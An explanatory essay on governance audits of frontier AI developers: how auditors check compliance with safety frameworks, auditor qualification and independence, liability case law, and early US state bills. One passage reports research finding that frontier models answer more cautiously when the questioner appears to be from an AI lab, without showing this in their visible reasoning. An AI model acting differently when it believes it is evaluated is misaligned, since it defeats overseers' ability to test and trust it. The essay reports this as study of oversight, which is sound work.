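# Who may audit frontier AI developers: auditor qualification, accreditation and liability

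## What a governance audit of a frontier AI developer is, and what makes an auditor fit

A governance audit of a frontier AI developer is an outside examination of how the company manages risk and makes decisions. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. US laws identify them by how much computation they use in training and, for the heavier duties, also by their revenue or spending. A governance auditor examines the company's rules, staff and records of its decisions, and may do little or no testing of its models.

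*Auditing large language models* (2023) distinguishes governance audits from audits of a model before release and audits of the products that other firms build on it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes similar layers for a company's own auditors, with a middle layer for the technical and organisational systems around the model. Developers have mostly brought in outside assessors by choice, but an Illinois law of July 2026 will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says this duty begins on 1 January 2028.

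### The framework, and an invented case

A governance audit starts from the developer's frontier AI framework, which is its written protocol for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control over an AI system. Twelve companies had published one by May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025), which explains how an outsider could check whether a company follows its own framework.

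California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* now requires large developers to publish a framework covering ten matters. Under its central provisions, the developer sets thresholds, meaning levels of capability at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and assesses its models against them. It applies mitigations based on the results, then reviews both the assessments and the mitigations before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. The developer must also describe how it secures unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters produced by training), responds to safety incidents, uses outside assessors and published standards, and decides when to revise the framework. The framework must also cover the risks from models in internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Finally, it must describe the internal governance that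 ensures all of this happens, which is the governance auditor's main area of expertise.

Under the section, developers largely decide what to promise. A developer must comply with whatever it wrote, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. It therefore sets much of the standard it is audited against, and a developer that promises little will find it easier to pass.

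In a hypothetical case, Developer D promises in its framework to test each new model, before release, for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. D also promises to keep its model weights at an "industry-leading" level of security. Auditor A charges $2 million and signs a statement that D substantially complied with its framework. But D had released one model without the promised biological-weapons test, and that model later contributes to injuries and $1 billion of damage.

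The damage in the example is 500 times the fee, and the fee is at least plausible. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) put the cost of a limited audit lasting a few weeks to a few months at $300,000 to $600,000, a deeper one at $1 million or more, and continuous oversight at several million dollars a year. They call these loose estimates with very high uncertainty.

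### What the auditor examines

Homewood and colleagues sort the possible evidence into four tiers. Structural sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes, would show A who at D had the authority to approve a release. Procedural sources, such as internal reports, request tickets and approval emails, record how the company carried out its policies. A would probably find the missing test there, as an approval with no test report. For the operational tier, the auditor interviews staff, sits in on meetings and follows a process from start to finish. The technical tier consists of evaluation results, system logs and access to the models. Deeper tiers give firmer findings, but they also expose more secrets and take more of the company's time, so D would have reasons, some of them good, to limit A to the shallower tiers.

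How much an auditor can learn from documents is disputed. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks an auditor with a million documents is no better off than one with none, and that auditors primarily need access to people. That may be overstated for a promise as concrete as D's test, where one missing report settles whether the promise was kept. People are also an imperfect source. Homewood and colleagues give several reasons employees might hold back, including fear of retaliation and a financial stake in the launch.

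Much of the work is testing internal controls, which are the policies, processes and technical measures that a company uses to modify a risk. D could have turned its first promise into a control by requiring a named person to file the test report before anyone could approve a release. A would then check a sample of releases, and each would pass or fail. But if D had released ten models, one of them untested, and A had checked three at random, A would have had a 70% chance of missing the untested one, however carefully it checked.

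The security promise is hard to check this way because it leaves unclear which companies make up the industry, which measures count, and whether "leading" means first or merely among the best. A could measure D against a published security standard, but A would then be rewriting the promise. Homewood and colleagues found similarly vague wording in real frameworks. For instance, Anthropic states that it "may" seek outside expert input before certain decisions, a commitment it can hardly break. They suggest that a reviewer faced with such wording might report that it cannot determine compliance. Such wording is a particular problem for accountants, whose standards for signed opinions call for criteria they can measure against.

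### Three kinds of examination

A compliance audit checks whether the developer did what its framework or the law requires. The auditor must be able to trace a decision through the records, choose a sample, interview people, and notice when something that should be in the file is missing. Auditor A needs no training in virology to discover that D skipped a test, although A would need some help to tell a serious test from a token one.

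Even if D had run the test, it might have been too easy, or D might have set the threshold so high that no plausible model would reach it. An adequacy assessment is a judgment of whether the framework, if followed, reduces risk enough. It requires knowledge of how an attacker would make a weapon, what help a model gives beyond a search engine and a textbook, and how safeguards fail under pressure. It also requires a view on how much risk is acceptable, and no profession has special authority on that.

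A clean compliance audit of a weak framework can therefore be accurate but of little use. *Auditing large language models* argued that compliance checks alone were unlikely to give adequate assurance, partly because the standards to check against did not yet exist. It proposed a governance audit that combined compliance checks with a broader review. The auditor would assess whether the company's structures were adequate, compile a dated record of how the model was developed, and map who was responsible for what. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites an earlier example of a narrow mandate, New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, whose scope appears to have been too limited to change employers' behaviour meaningfully.

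Model evaluation is a separate discipline that uses experiments to find out what a model can do or how it behaves. It requires machine-learning engineers, people who can design a fair test, and specialists in the danger being tested for. The results can be hard to interpret. Krywko reports work from August 2026 by Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, whose researchers kept the tasks the same but varied who appeared to be asking. Frontier models tended to answer more cautiously when the questioner appeared to work at an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but newer models' visible reasoning no longer showed that they had recognised the questioner.

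Even a sound evaluation covers only the model tested. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to treat one well-behaved part as evidence about the whole company. Developers keep many versions of their models, some for internal use only, and they change filters and settings after a test. An evaluator who spent three months on D's best-known model would have learned nothing about the release that D failed to test.

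### Who could do the work

Three professions are candidates, and none of them was built for this job.

Accounting firms have the most experience signing opinions that third parties rely on. The Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) audited every company in the S&P 500 index in 2017, and they have since taken on compliance audits under the EU's Digital Services Act. They know how to gather and document evidence, and banks and defence companies already trust them with confidential information. However, they lack knowledge of frontier AI. They may also not want the business, since it is small compared with their existing work and a failure could damage their reputation.

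Certification bodies audit an organisation against a published standard and issue a certificate if it passes. Their strength is auditing management systems, the procedures an organisation uses to set its own rules and check that it follows them. Anthropic holds a certificate for ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard, and ISO/IEC 42001 is the equivalent for managing AI. This method depends on a standard that many organisations share, but each frontier AI developer writes its own framework. Homewood and colleagues did not rate certification bodies as a class. The nearest groups in their comparison are specialist AI audit firms and security audit firms. Some specialist AI audit firms check clients against ISO/IEC 42001, but they mostly work with companies that use AI built by others. Security audit firms handle secrets well but know little about frontier models.

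AI safety evaluators and research groups, such as METR and Apollo Research, know the models best. Developers have given them access before, so some of the arrangements for it already exist. But these groups are small, and they depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. In May 2025 Homewood and colleagues wrote that they had no experience of compliance reviews, but METR has since reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

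| Ratings by Homewood and colleagues, May 2025 | Big Four accounting firms | AI audit firms | Security audit firms | AI evaluation firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI expertise | Low | Medium | Low | High |
| Risk management expertise | High | Medium | High | Medium |
| Compliance review expertise | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Public reputation | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Handling of sensitive information | High | Low | High | Medium |

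These ratings rest on the researchers' judgment rather than measurement, and the researchers' affiliations include METR. Still, the pattern is hard to dispute. Accountants and evaluators have nearly opposite strengths, so the obvious answer is to combine them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, agrees that an assessment needs both technical evaluators and assurance professionals, and that neither background alone qualifies anyone to judge everything. Desai heads a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and stands to gain business from demand for qualified assessors.

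A combined team can leave gaps in the audit. If A's accountants and the evaluators each assumed that the other had confirmed which tests D ran, each could blame the other for the omission. Brundage and colleagues would have a lead auditor take responsibility for the whole audit. Chiodo sets a much higher bar, telling Krywko that the audit team must mirror the development team role for role, because a role with no counterpart goes unaudited. That seems roughly right for an adequacy assessment but excessive for a compliance audit.

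### What makes an auditor fit

To be fit, an auditor needs competence, independence, supervision and answerability for error. Competence means having the knowledge and skill for the particular examination, so an auditor can be fit for a compliance audit but not for an adequacy assessment of the same company. Independence means freedom from interests and relationships that would bias the auditor's judgment. Supervision means that someone other than the auditor and the client inspects the work and can act on what they find. Answerability for error means that the auditor faces damages, a fine or the loss of the right to practise when its opinion is wrong through its own fault.

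Independence is the hardest requirement to secure while D chooses and pays A. Brundage and colleagues want fees that do not depend on the result and lead auditors who own no shares in the client, but they concede that an auditor may still hope for next year's contract. Other professions treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. Because there are so few frontier developers, a specialist auditor could exceed that threshold with one engagement. The $2 million from D would be a tiny share of a Big Four firm's income, but a small research group might need it to survive. Desai adds that independence is also threatened when a firm assesses controls it helped to design.

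Competence and independence can also conflict. An auditor learns most by spending time among the staff, which is why Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 to embed outside evaluators in AI companies. Chiodo wants auditors to have access to people above all, but fears that embedded evaluators will befriend the staff and find it difficult to criticise them.

Almost no one supervises this work so far, though Brundage and colleagues propose a body to audit the auditors. The usual ways to vouch for a professional are accreditation, certification, licensing and registration. People use these words loosely, and the National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022) criticizes how much the terminology varies between American states.

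Accreditation is formal recognition by an authoritative body that a certifier, laboratory or auditor is fit to do a specific kind of checking. The definition in the international standard ISO/IEC 17000, which Gaia-X's *Accreditation* reproduces, includes competence, impartiality and consistent operation. An accreditor assessing a medical laboratory, for instance, examines whether the laboratory can be relied on to test blood samples properly, but does not retest the samples itself.

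Certification is one level below accreditation. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) quotes ISO's definition of it as a third party's attestation about a product, process, system or person. For example, a food factory with a certificate for ISO 22000, the food-safety standard, has satisfied a certifier, and an accreditation body may have examined that certifier. According to ANSI's *How Do Credentials Differ?*, an issuer can withdraw a person's certification for incompetence or unethical behaviour, but cannot withdraw a certificate of attendance at a course.

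A licence is permission from the state, and practising without one is illegal. Auburn University's *PayEvaluator Definitions* (2024) includes plumbers, electricians and public accountants among its examples. Public accountants, one of the three candidate professions, therefore already work under licence, though for a different task.

Registration is entry on an official list. A new company puts its name and address on the public register of companies, and usually nobody checks whether its directors are competent. Registration can also come with conditions. In September 2026, California legislated for a state registry of AI auditors, and CIO Dive reports that it comes with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

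## When auditors pay for a negligent opinion: the law from 1931 onwards

Where no special statute applies, an auditor's liability for a bad opinion depends on the ordinary law of negligence. A claimant must show that the auditor owed them a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable care towards them), that the work fell below a reasonable professional standard, and that this failure caused their loss.

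Auditor A owes a duty to Developer D, which hired it. It is harder to say what A owes to people who read its opinion without paying for it, or who never read it and suffer harm anyway. Courts worked out most of the law on this in cases about company accounts, where the claimants had lost money. They reason differently about physical harm, and a failed AI audit could lead to both kinds of claim.

### Readers who lose money

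The American case law starts with Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer whose accountants certified its balance sheet for the end of 1923. They knew that Stern depended on loans and gave it 32 numbered copies of their certificate, but no one told them which lenders would see it. The balance sheet showed a net worth of about $1.07 million, but Stern was insolvent. An employee had added $706,843 of fictitious sales to the ledger by hand. The 17 invoices behind that entry were visibly irregular, and a jury could have concluded that the accountants never looked at them. Ultramares, a finance company, relied on the certificate when it lent Stern money, and lost that money when Stern went bankrupt.

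In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931), the New York Court of Appeals accepted that the audit was negligent but set aside the lender's award of $187,576. Chief Judge Cardozo feared that a duty to every creditor and investor would create "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He contrasted the case with an earlier one in which public weighers had certified the weight of a load of beans and given the buyer a copy. The weighers owed the buyer a duty because the certificate's purpose was to inform that buyer. Touche's certificate mainly served its client, Stern, which could show it to anyone. Accountants who were negligent but honest were therefore liable only to their client.

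The court did not extend that protection to fraud, and it ordered a new trial on that claim. The accountants had certified, as a fact they knew, that the balance sheet agreed with the books. Under the ruling, an auditor who states a fact as known without checking it can be liable for deceit, even if it believed the statement. It can be liable to the lenders and investors it expected to see the certificate. The accountants replied that they had sampled about 200 invoices. The court thought sampling was probably good enough for regular entries, but not for an entry that should have made the accountants suspicious.

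If A wrote that it had verified every promised test but had never opened the file on the untested model, even readers to whom it owed no duty of care could therefore sue it for deceit. A would be safer saying that D had "in our opinion" substantially complied, unless A's grounds were so weak that it could not have believed this.

The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, took a broader view in Hedley Byrne v. Heller (1964). Heller, a bank, gave a favourable reference for its customer Easipower, free of charge and with a disclaimer of responsibility. Easipower went into liquidation and Hedley Byrne, which had relied on the reference, lost £17,000, according to Sapienza University of Rome's *Hedley Byrne Heller*. The court ruled for the bank because of the disclaimer, but it also held that a person who gives information can owe a duty of care to someone with whom they have no contract.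 The judgment, as quoted in *Banker’s Liability for Negligent Reference*, describes this as a responsibility "voluntarily accepted or undertaken".

A might try to avoid that responsibility by writing that only D may rely on its opinion, but such wording does not always work. In Smith v. Eric S. Bush, a surveyor valued a house for a mortgage lender, and the buyer, who had paid the surveyor's fee, relied on the valuation. The House of Lords held the surveyor liable to the buyer and used a statute on unfair contract terms to strike down the clause excluding liability.

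Many American courts follow section 552 of the Second Restatement of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of the common law. Under section 552, people who negligently supply false information to guide others in business are liable only to the person or limited group they mean to guide, or know their client means to guide. The loss must also come from the transaction the supplier had in mind or a substantially similar one.

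The Restatement illustrates the rule with bank loans. An auditor who knows that the client wants the audit report to get a $50,000 loan can be liable to the lender, even without knowing the lender's name. If the auditor agreed that the report would go only to one specified bank, it is not liable to others. An auditor who carries out an ordinary annual audit for no particular purpose is generally not liable to lenders, even if it knows that they often read such reports. An annual AI compliance audit looks most like this last example.

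### What the audit was for

In *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords asked what purpose the audit served. Fidelity, an electrical manufacturer, had reported a pre-tax profit of about £1.3 million. Caparo bought shares in Fidelity, then took it over, and later alleged that it had actually lost more than £400,000. Caparo sued the auditors both as an investor and as an existing shareholder.

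Caparo lost on both grounds. Parliament required company audits so that shareholders could exercise their rights together at the general meeting, not to help anyone decide which shares to buy. Lord Bridge held that an auditor owes a claimant a duty of care only if it knows that its statement will reach the claimant, individually or as part of an identifiable class, in connection with a particular transaction or type of transaction. The auditor must also know that the claimant is very likely to rely on the statement. He added that only Parliament should create a duty to everyone who might foreseeably rely on the accounts.

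Under this reasoning, who could sue an AI auditor would depend partly on the purpose of the audit law. If a legislature required audits to protect the public from catastrophic harm, an investor who used A's opinion to value D would be in much the same position as Caparo. An injured member of the public could at least argue that the legislature meant the audits to protect them.

The California Supreme Court's *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co* (1992) gives the fullest explanation of why courts limit auditors' liability. Arthur Young audited Osborne Computer, which made the first mass-market portable personal computer, and gave a clean opinion on accounts that showed a $69,000 profit for 1982. An expert for the investors who sued put the true result at a loss of more than $3 million and identified over 40 deficiencies in the audit. One of Arthur Young's own senior auditors had found $1.3 million in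 unrecorded liabilities and recommended writing to Osborne's board about weaknesses in its controls, but his superiors did not follow the recommendation. Osborne went bankrupt in September 1983.

The jury rejected the claims of fraud and negligent misrepresentation but awarded the investors about $4.3 million for professional negligence. The court held, by five votes to two, that an auditor owes a general duty of care only to its client. Others can sue over a negligent misstatement in the report if they meet the conditions of section 552. Liability for intentional fraud extends further, to anyone whose reliance the auditor could reasonably foresee.

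The court was mainly concerned that auditors' liability would be out of proportion to their fault. The client controls the records and decides who sees the report, but it has often collapsed by the time investors sue, which leaves the auditor as the only solvent defendant. The court also thought that investors could protect themselves by contract, for instance by commissioning their own audit. It expected wider liability to make audits more expensive and harder to obtain without improving their quality much.

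Some of these arguments fit Auditor A better than others. The gap between A's fee and the damage is the kind of disproportion the court feared, and the shortage of qualified AI auditors makes its warning about supply more persuasive. But a large AI developer, unlike Stern or Osborne, may well survive a disaster and be able to pay. A person injured in an attack also had no chance to negotiate for their own audit, as an investor can.

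A few courts made auditors liable to a wider range of foreseeable readers. New Jersey's highest court argued in 1983 that this would encourage more thorough audits, and that audit firms could insure themselves and pass on the cost. It still limited liability to people who received the accounts from the company for its proper business purposes. The California Supreme Court objected that this limit had no principled basis, since an auditor can foresee its report reaching almost anyone.

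By the California court's count in 1992, only New Jersey, Wisconsin and Mississippi had endorsed foreseeability rules. At least 17 state and federal decisions had endorsed section 552, and at least nine states had the stricter requirement of a contract with the auditor or something close to one. New York is among them. Since 1985 it has required the accountant to know that a particular party will rely on the report for a particular purpose, and to have done something that links the accountant to that party, such as dealing with the party directly. The court noted that New York had given no reason for requiring the link.

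### People who suffer physical harm

A manufacturer that carelessly sold a dangerous car could be liable to a stranger hurt by it, but Cardozo would not extend that rule to "the explosive power resident in words". A court quoted in Harvard's *Economic Harm* applies ordinary negligence principles when a professional's carelessness injures a third party, and narrower ones when the third party only loses money. A is hard to place under these distinctions because it produces only words, but the loss may be bodily injury.

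The main American rule is section 324A of the Second Restatement of Torts. It covers a person who undertakes a service for a client and should recognise that the service is necessary to protect a third party. If the provider performs it carelessly and the third party suffers physical harm as a result, the provider can be liable if the carelessness increased the risk, if the provider had taken over a duty that the client owed to the third party, or if the client or the third party relied on the service. Any one of these conditions is enough, so the injured person does not need to have read the auditor's opinion.

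One of the Restatement's illustrations closely resembles a safety audit. A company hires a firm to inspect its office lift, the inspector carelessly reports that the lift is in good condition, and the lift then falls and injures a worker. The inspection firm can be liable to the worker. Advocate's *Absent a special relationship between plaintiff and defendant* states that California has adopted section 324A, and a ruling from the Delaware Courts states that Delaware has too.

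The rule has limits, as the Tennessee Supreme Court showed in *Charles Grogan v. Daniel Uggla, et al* (2017). A home inspector examined a house for its buyer and reported problems with the floor of a second-storey deck, but none with the railing. The builder had fastened the railing with interior finishing nails, and it later collapsed, severely injuring a guest who fell. Three of the five justices ruled for the inspector. They reasoned that he owed only the duties he had taken on, and he had agreed to a visual inspection rather than a check against building codes. His contract also said the report was solely for the client's benefit, and the state's rules for home inspectors supported the same conclusion.

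A could put similar language in its contract with D, but that language would be less convincing if a statute required the audit for public safety. The scope of the work might protect A better. If A had agreed only to check whether D followed its framework, an injured person could not easily blame A for failing to notice that the framework was weak. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, likewise held that a company had no duty to provide comprehensive safety training it had never undertaken to give. The missing biological-weapons test is different because checking for it was part of A's job.

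In *Wilson v. Rebsamen Ins., Inc* (1997), a consulting firm had agreed to carry out safety inspections at a construction site and to keep the premises safe. The Arkansas Supreme Court held that such a firm owes a duty to a third party injured through its negligence. It relied on the second part of section 324A because the firm had taken over a duty of the site's owner. An auditor that only reports on D's compliance has probably not taken over D's duty to test its models. An auditor with the power to block a release would be closer to the Arkansas firm.

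An inspector who finds a danger may also have no duty to tell the people at risk. In *Reeser v. NGK North American, Inc* (2011), the Pennsylvania Superior Court considered a claim against an engineering firm that had measured illegal emissions from a beryllium plant. The firm had told the plant's owners but not the government or the neighbours, one of whom later alleged that the emissions had made her ill. The trial court had ruled for the firm. The case suggests that A would need clear terms on whom it must alert if it finds something dangerous and D does nothing.

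A second American rule, section 311, covers false information that leads to physical harm. In one of its illustrations, an inspector certifies a dangerous boiler as safe. The Tennessee justices declined to apply the section to the home inspector because he had only failed to mention the railing and had never called it safe. A is closer to the boiler inspector because it stated that D complied. But section 311 applies only if someone acted in reasonable reliance on the statement and that action caused the harm.

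English judges have been cautious about holding inspectors liable, even when physical damage is foreseeable. In 1986 the cargo ship *Nicholas H* developed cracks in its hull during a voyage. A surveyor from its classification society, a body that inspects ships and certifies their condition, recommended permanent repairs in dry dock. The owners objected to the cost. After temporary repairs the surveyor changed his mind and let the ship sail, and it sank a week later with cargo worth more than $6 million. The cargo owners recovered about $500,000 from the shipowner, whose liability the law capped, and sued the society for the rest.

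In *Marc Rich & Co AG v Bishop Rock Marine Co Ltd* (1995), the House of Lords rejected the cargo owners' claim by four votes to one, although the parties had asked the court to assume that the surveyor was careless and that his carelessness caused the loss. The majority held that a duty of care required a sufficiently close relationship between the classification society and the cargo owners, and that imposing one must also be fair, just and reasonable. Lord Steyn considered the damage indirect, unlike the damage a surveyor would cause by dropping a lit cigarette into a hold full of combustible cargo. The shipowner was also primarily responsible for sending out a seaworthy ship, as the CML CMI Database notes.

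Lord Lloyd, who dissented, thought the relationship could hardly have been closer, because the surveyor knew that the cargo was on board and would be lost if the ship sank. He also saw no reason why the shipowner's contract with the cargo owners should excuse a careless third party. His argument seems stronger when people are hurt, because they have no contract that allocates the risk. In Perrett v. Collins (1998), the English Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had certified a home-built aircraft as fit to fly owed a duty to a passenger injured in it.

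The closest European parallel to a failed AI audit is the litigation over breast implants made by the French company PIP, which had secretly used industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification body, had approved PIP's quality system and made inspection visits without discovering the fraud. In Schmitt v. TÜV Rheinland (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a certifier had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine the manufacturer's business records. But a certifier with evidence that a device might not meet the requirements had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court accepted that the certifier's role was meant to protect patients, but left the conditions for claiming damages to national law.

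Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted in 2020 that a patient could in principle sue the certifier, TÜV Rheinland. That year, the EU court held that the EU's general ban on nationality discrimination did not prevent PIP's insurer from covering only implants used in France, which gave patients elsewhere more reason to pursue TÜV Rheinland. The Paris Court of Appeal held in 2021 that the certifier had been negligent. Under the EU court's approach, A would not have to search every file at D, but it could not ignore a release approval with no test report attached.

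### Licensed accountants in Illinois

Illinois has a separate liability rule for accountants, which matters because its AI law will require yearly audits. Section 30.1 of the Illinois Public Accounting Act protects people and firms licensed or authorised under that Act against most negligence claims by anyone who has no contract with them. Such a claimant must show fraud or intentional misrepresentation, or that the accountant knew that a primary intent of the client was for the work to benefit or influence that particular claimant. Accountants can limit their liability further by naming the intended readers in writing and sending them a copy.

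The section refers to civil damages in general, with no exception for bodily injury, so a licensed firm could try to use it against an injured member of the public as well as an investor. The firm would first have to persuade a court that an AI governance audit is one of the professional services the section covers, which is less obvious than for a financial audit.

A research group or evaluation firm without an accounting licence gets no protection from the section and would have to rely on ordinary case law. Two auditors could do the same work for D, make the same mistake and face different claims. This gives accounting firms an advantage unrelated to how well they understand AI. A legislature could remove the difference by granting immunity to AI auditors generally or capping their liability.

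### Four claims against Auditor A

Suppose A negligently overlooked the missing test but did not commit fraud. The table shows who could establish a duty of care, leaving aside the Illinois statute.

| Claimant | New York | Section 552, as in California | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer D | Yes, as the client | Yes, as the client | Yes, as the client |
| Investor in D | Only if A knew of the investor's reliance and dealt with it or formed a similar link | Only if A knew that D wanted the opinion for that investment or one much like it | Only if A knew that the opinion would reach the investor for such a purchase |
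| Business customer of D | Same conditions as for the investor | Possible if D wanted the opinion to win a limited group of customers | Possible if A knew that such customers would use it to decide whether to buy |
| Injured member of the public | Depends on the rules for physical harm | Depends on sections 324A and 311 instead | Uncertain, and depends on closeness and fairness |

**Developer D** has the easiest duty to prove, but causation is difficult. Someone at D knew that the company had released the model without the test, so D cannot easily say that A's opinion misled it. Its case would be stronger if the release team had concealed the omission and the board had hired A to catch that kind of failure. A court would then have to decide whether the team's knowledge counts as the company's. D would also have to show that its board would have acted on a correct report in time to prevent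 the damage.

**An investor** who found A's opinion on D's website would probably have no claim for negligence. But if D told A that it needed the opinion to close a $50 million funding round, Section 552 could apply even if A did not know the investor's name. New York courts would still look for a link between A and the investor. The investor must also prove that it would have stayed out, or paid less, if A had reported the missing test. The judges in *Bily* doubted similar claims from Osborne's investors, who had been drawn by rapid growth and the hope of a quick profit, and people who invest in AI companies may have similar motives.

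Investors can also sue under federal securities law. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, an accountant or other expert can be liable for a false statement in the registration document for a sale of shares if they agreed to be named as having prepared or certified that part of the document. Experts can defend themselves by showing that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement. Damages cannot exceed the amount of the offering. If D included A's opinion in such a document with A's consent, buyers of the shares could sue A under section 11 even if they had never dealt with A.

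**A business customer**, such as a hospital group that built its software on D's model, might lose money when D withdraws the model after the attack. Its best evidence would be a tender that required an independent audit, and proof that A knew D would submit the opinion with its bid. If D sent the opinion to thousands of customers, A could argue that the group was no longer limited. The hospital group would also need to show that it would otherwise have chosen another supplier. A customer that cared mostly about price and performance might have bought the model anyway.

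**An injured member of the public** has suffered the worst harm and probably faces the longest chain of causation. A signed its opinion after D had released the model, so the opinion did not cause the release. The claimant would have to show that a correct report would have led D to run the test, that the test would have revealed the danger, that D would then have restricted the model before the attacker used it, and that the attacker would have failed without it. If the chances of these steps were 80%, 70%, 70% and 60%, each assuming the earlier steps had happened, the chance of all four would be about 24%. Civil courts normally require causation to be more likely than not, so this claim would fail even though each step was probable.

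Better evidence could shorten the chain. Records might show that D had always withdrawn models that failed the test, or the attacker's own logs might show how much the model had helped. The claimant would also have a stronger case if A had given its opinion before the release and D had made the release conditional on it. A's mistake would then have allowed the release, much as the surveyor's change of mind allowed the *Nicholas H* to sail.

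## The first wording on who may audit: SB 1047, the RAISE Act and the EU code, 2024–2025

California, New York and the European Union drafted rules for outside checks on frontier developers in 2024 and 2025, but the drafters paid little attention to auditors' competence. Neither state enacted its audit clause. The EU finished its text, which sets qualifications for people who test models but not for people who audit companies.

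### An auditor who follows best practices

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. The bill covered developers of models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required each developer, every year from 2026, to hire "a third-party auditor that conducts audits consistent with best practices for auditors".

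The bill's only other requirement for auditors was that the audit be independent, which it did not define. It set no minimum training or experience and did not mention knowledge of AI. It also did not say which auditors' practices counted. An accounting firm would have followed the standards for signed opinions, a security firm would have followed its own methods for testing defences, and both could have claimed to comply.

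The audit would have covered compliance with a whole section of the bill, which required much more of developers than keeping their promises. They would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. They also could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Auditor A could hardly have reported on those duties without judging whether Developer D's tests and safeguards were good enough. That is an adequacy assessment, the harder kind of examination, but the bill did not require the auditor to have technical expertise.

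It did help the auditor in another way, by requiring a developer to write its safety protocol objectively and in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had complied. D's promise of "industry-leading" security would probably have failed that requirement. D also had to record its tests so that outsiders could replicate them, which would have made a missing test easier to spot.

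SB 1047 left the remaining details to California's Government Operations Agency, which had to issue binding rules by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, to ensure the "integrity, independence, efficiency, and effectiveness" of audits. That list omits competence, although the agency could have treated it as part of effectiveness. The rules had to be consistent with guidance from two federal bodies, the US AI Safety Institute and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and needed the approval of a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The bill reserved seats on the board for the open-source community, the AI industry, academics and experts in weapons, AI safety and cybersecurity, but none for members of an audit profession. Because the audits were due to begin a year before the rules, the first auditors might have had only "best practices" to follow.

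The lead auditor had to sign the report, "certifying the results". Signing puts a named person's reputation at stake, though the bill set no qualifications for the lead auditor either. Certifying results, rather than giving an opinion on them, could also expose the signer to a fraud claim like the one in *Ultramares*.

D would have had to publish a redacted version of the report and send a copy to the state's Attorney General, who could have asked for the full version. Publication alone would not have given investors a negligence claim against A, but the bill's public-safety purpose might have helped an injured member of the public bring one.

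#### The penalty for a bad auditor

The bill banned auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in the report, but the clause that set the penalty cited the wrong paragraph. It penalised auditors for violating paragraph (6), which required developers to publish the report, instead of paragraph (7), which contained the ban. A dishonest auditor would probably still have faced a penalty, because the same clause also penalised auditors who violated the other paragraphs intentionally or with reckless disregard.

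The size of the penalty is also unclear. The bill capped penalties at $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for a later one and $10 million in total for related violations. But it tied the $50,000 cap to violations of a different section, on companies that run large computing clusters, so the lower cap may not have applied to an auditor's first violation. In a third mistake, the bill directed auditors to follow rules issued under the subdivision on computing thresholds, when the audit rules came under the next subdivision. Three wrong references in so short a passage suggest that few people read the auditor provisions closely before the vote.

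If A had carelessly overlooked D's missing test, it would have owed no penalty, because carelessness is neither intentional nor reckless. If A had seen a release approval with no test report attached and decided not to ask about it, a court might have found recklessness. The lower cap would then have limited A's penalty to 2.5% of its $2 million fee. The Attorney General could also have sued for monetary damages over violations of the bill, but the text does not make clear whether an auditor could owe them. The bill left other laws in place, so most claims against A would have depended on ordinary negligence rules.

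### Two audit clauses that disappeared in 2025

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* originally included an audit duty. An early State Senate version listed the grounds on which a developer could redact its safety protocol or "audit report". According to Open States, which tracks state legislation, the Senate bill dates from 27 March 2025. Its sponsors amended it on 3 June and 9 June, and both houses passed it on 12 June.

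The amendment of 9 June, three days before the vote, most likely removed the audit duty. The law firm Willkie's summary of the bill that passed, *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025), lists a safety protocol, safeguards, a ban on releases that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and a yearly review of the protocol, but no audit. The yearly review comes closest, but the developer does it itself.

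Confusion about this influenced events in California. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection was considering SB 53, a narrower successor to SB 1047 by the same senator, Scott Wiener. The bill had no audit duty at that point. The committee's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), called New York's requirement for independent audits arguably the most significant difference between the two bills, and treated it as a reason to add one to SB 53. But its footnote linked to the 3 June version of New York's bill, so the committee seems to have been following a requirement that New York had dropped a month earlier.

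The committee also relied on a report by a working group that Newsom had convened after his veto. In the passage it quoted, the working group praised third-party evaluation partly because thousands of people could take part and partly because they lacked "commercial and contractual entanglement with AI developers". This is a good argument for letting independent researchers test models but a weaker one for compliance audits, because an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has that entanglement. The working group itself classed evaluators under contract to a developer separately, as "second-party contractors".

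#### What SB 53 would have required

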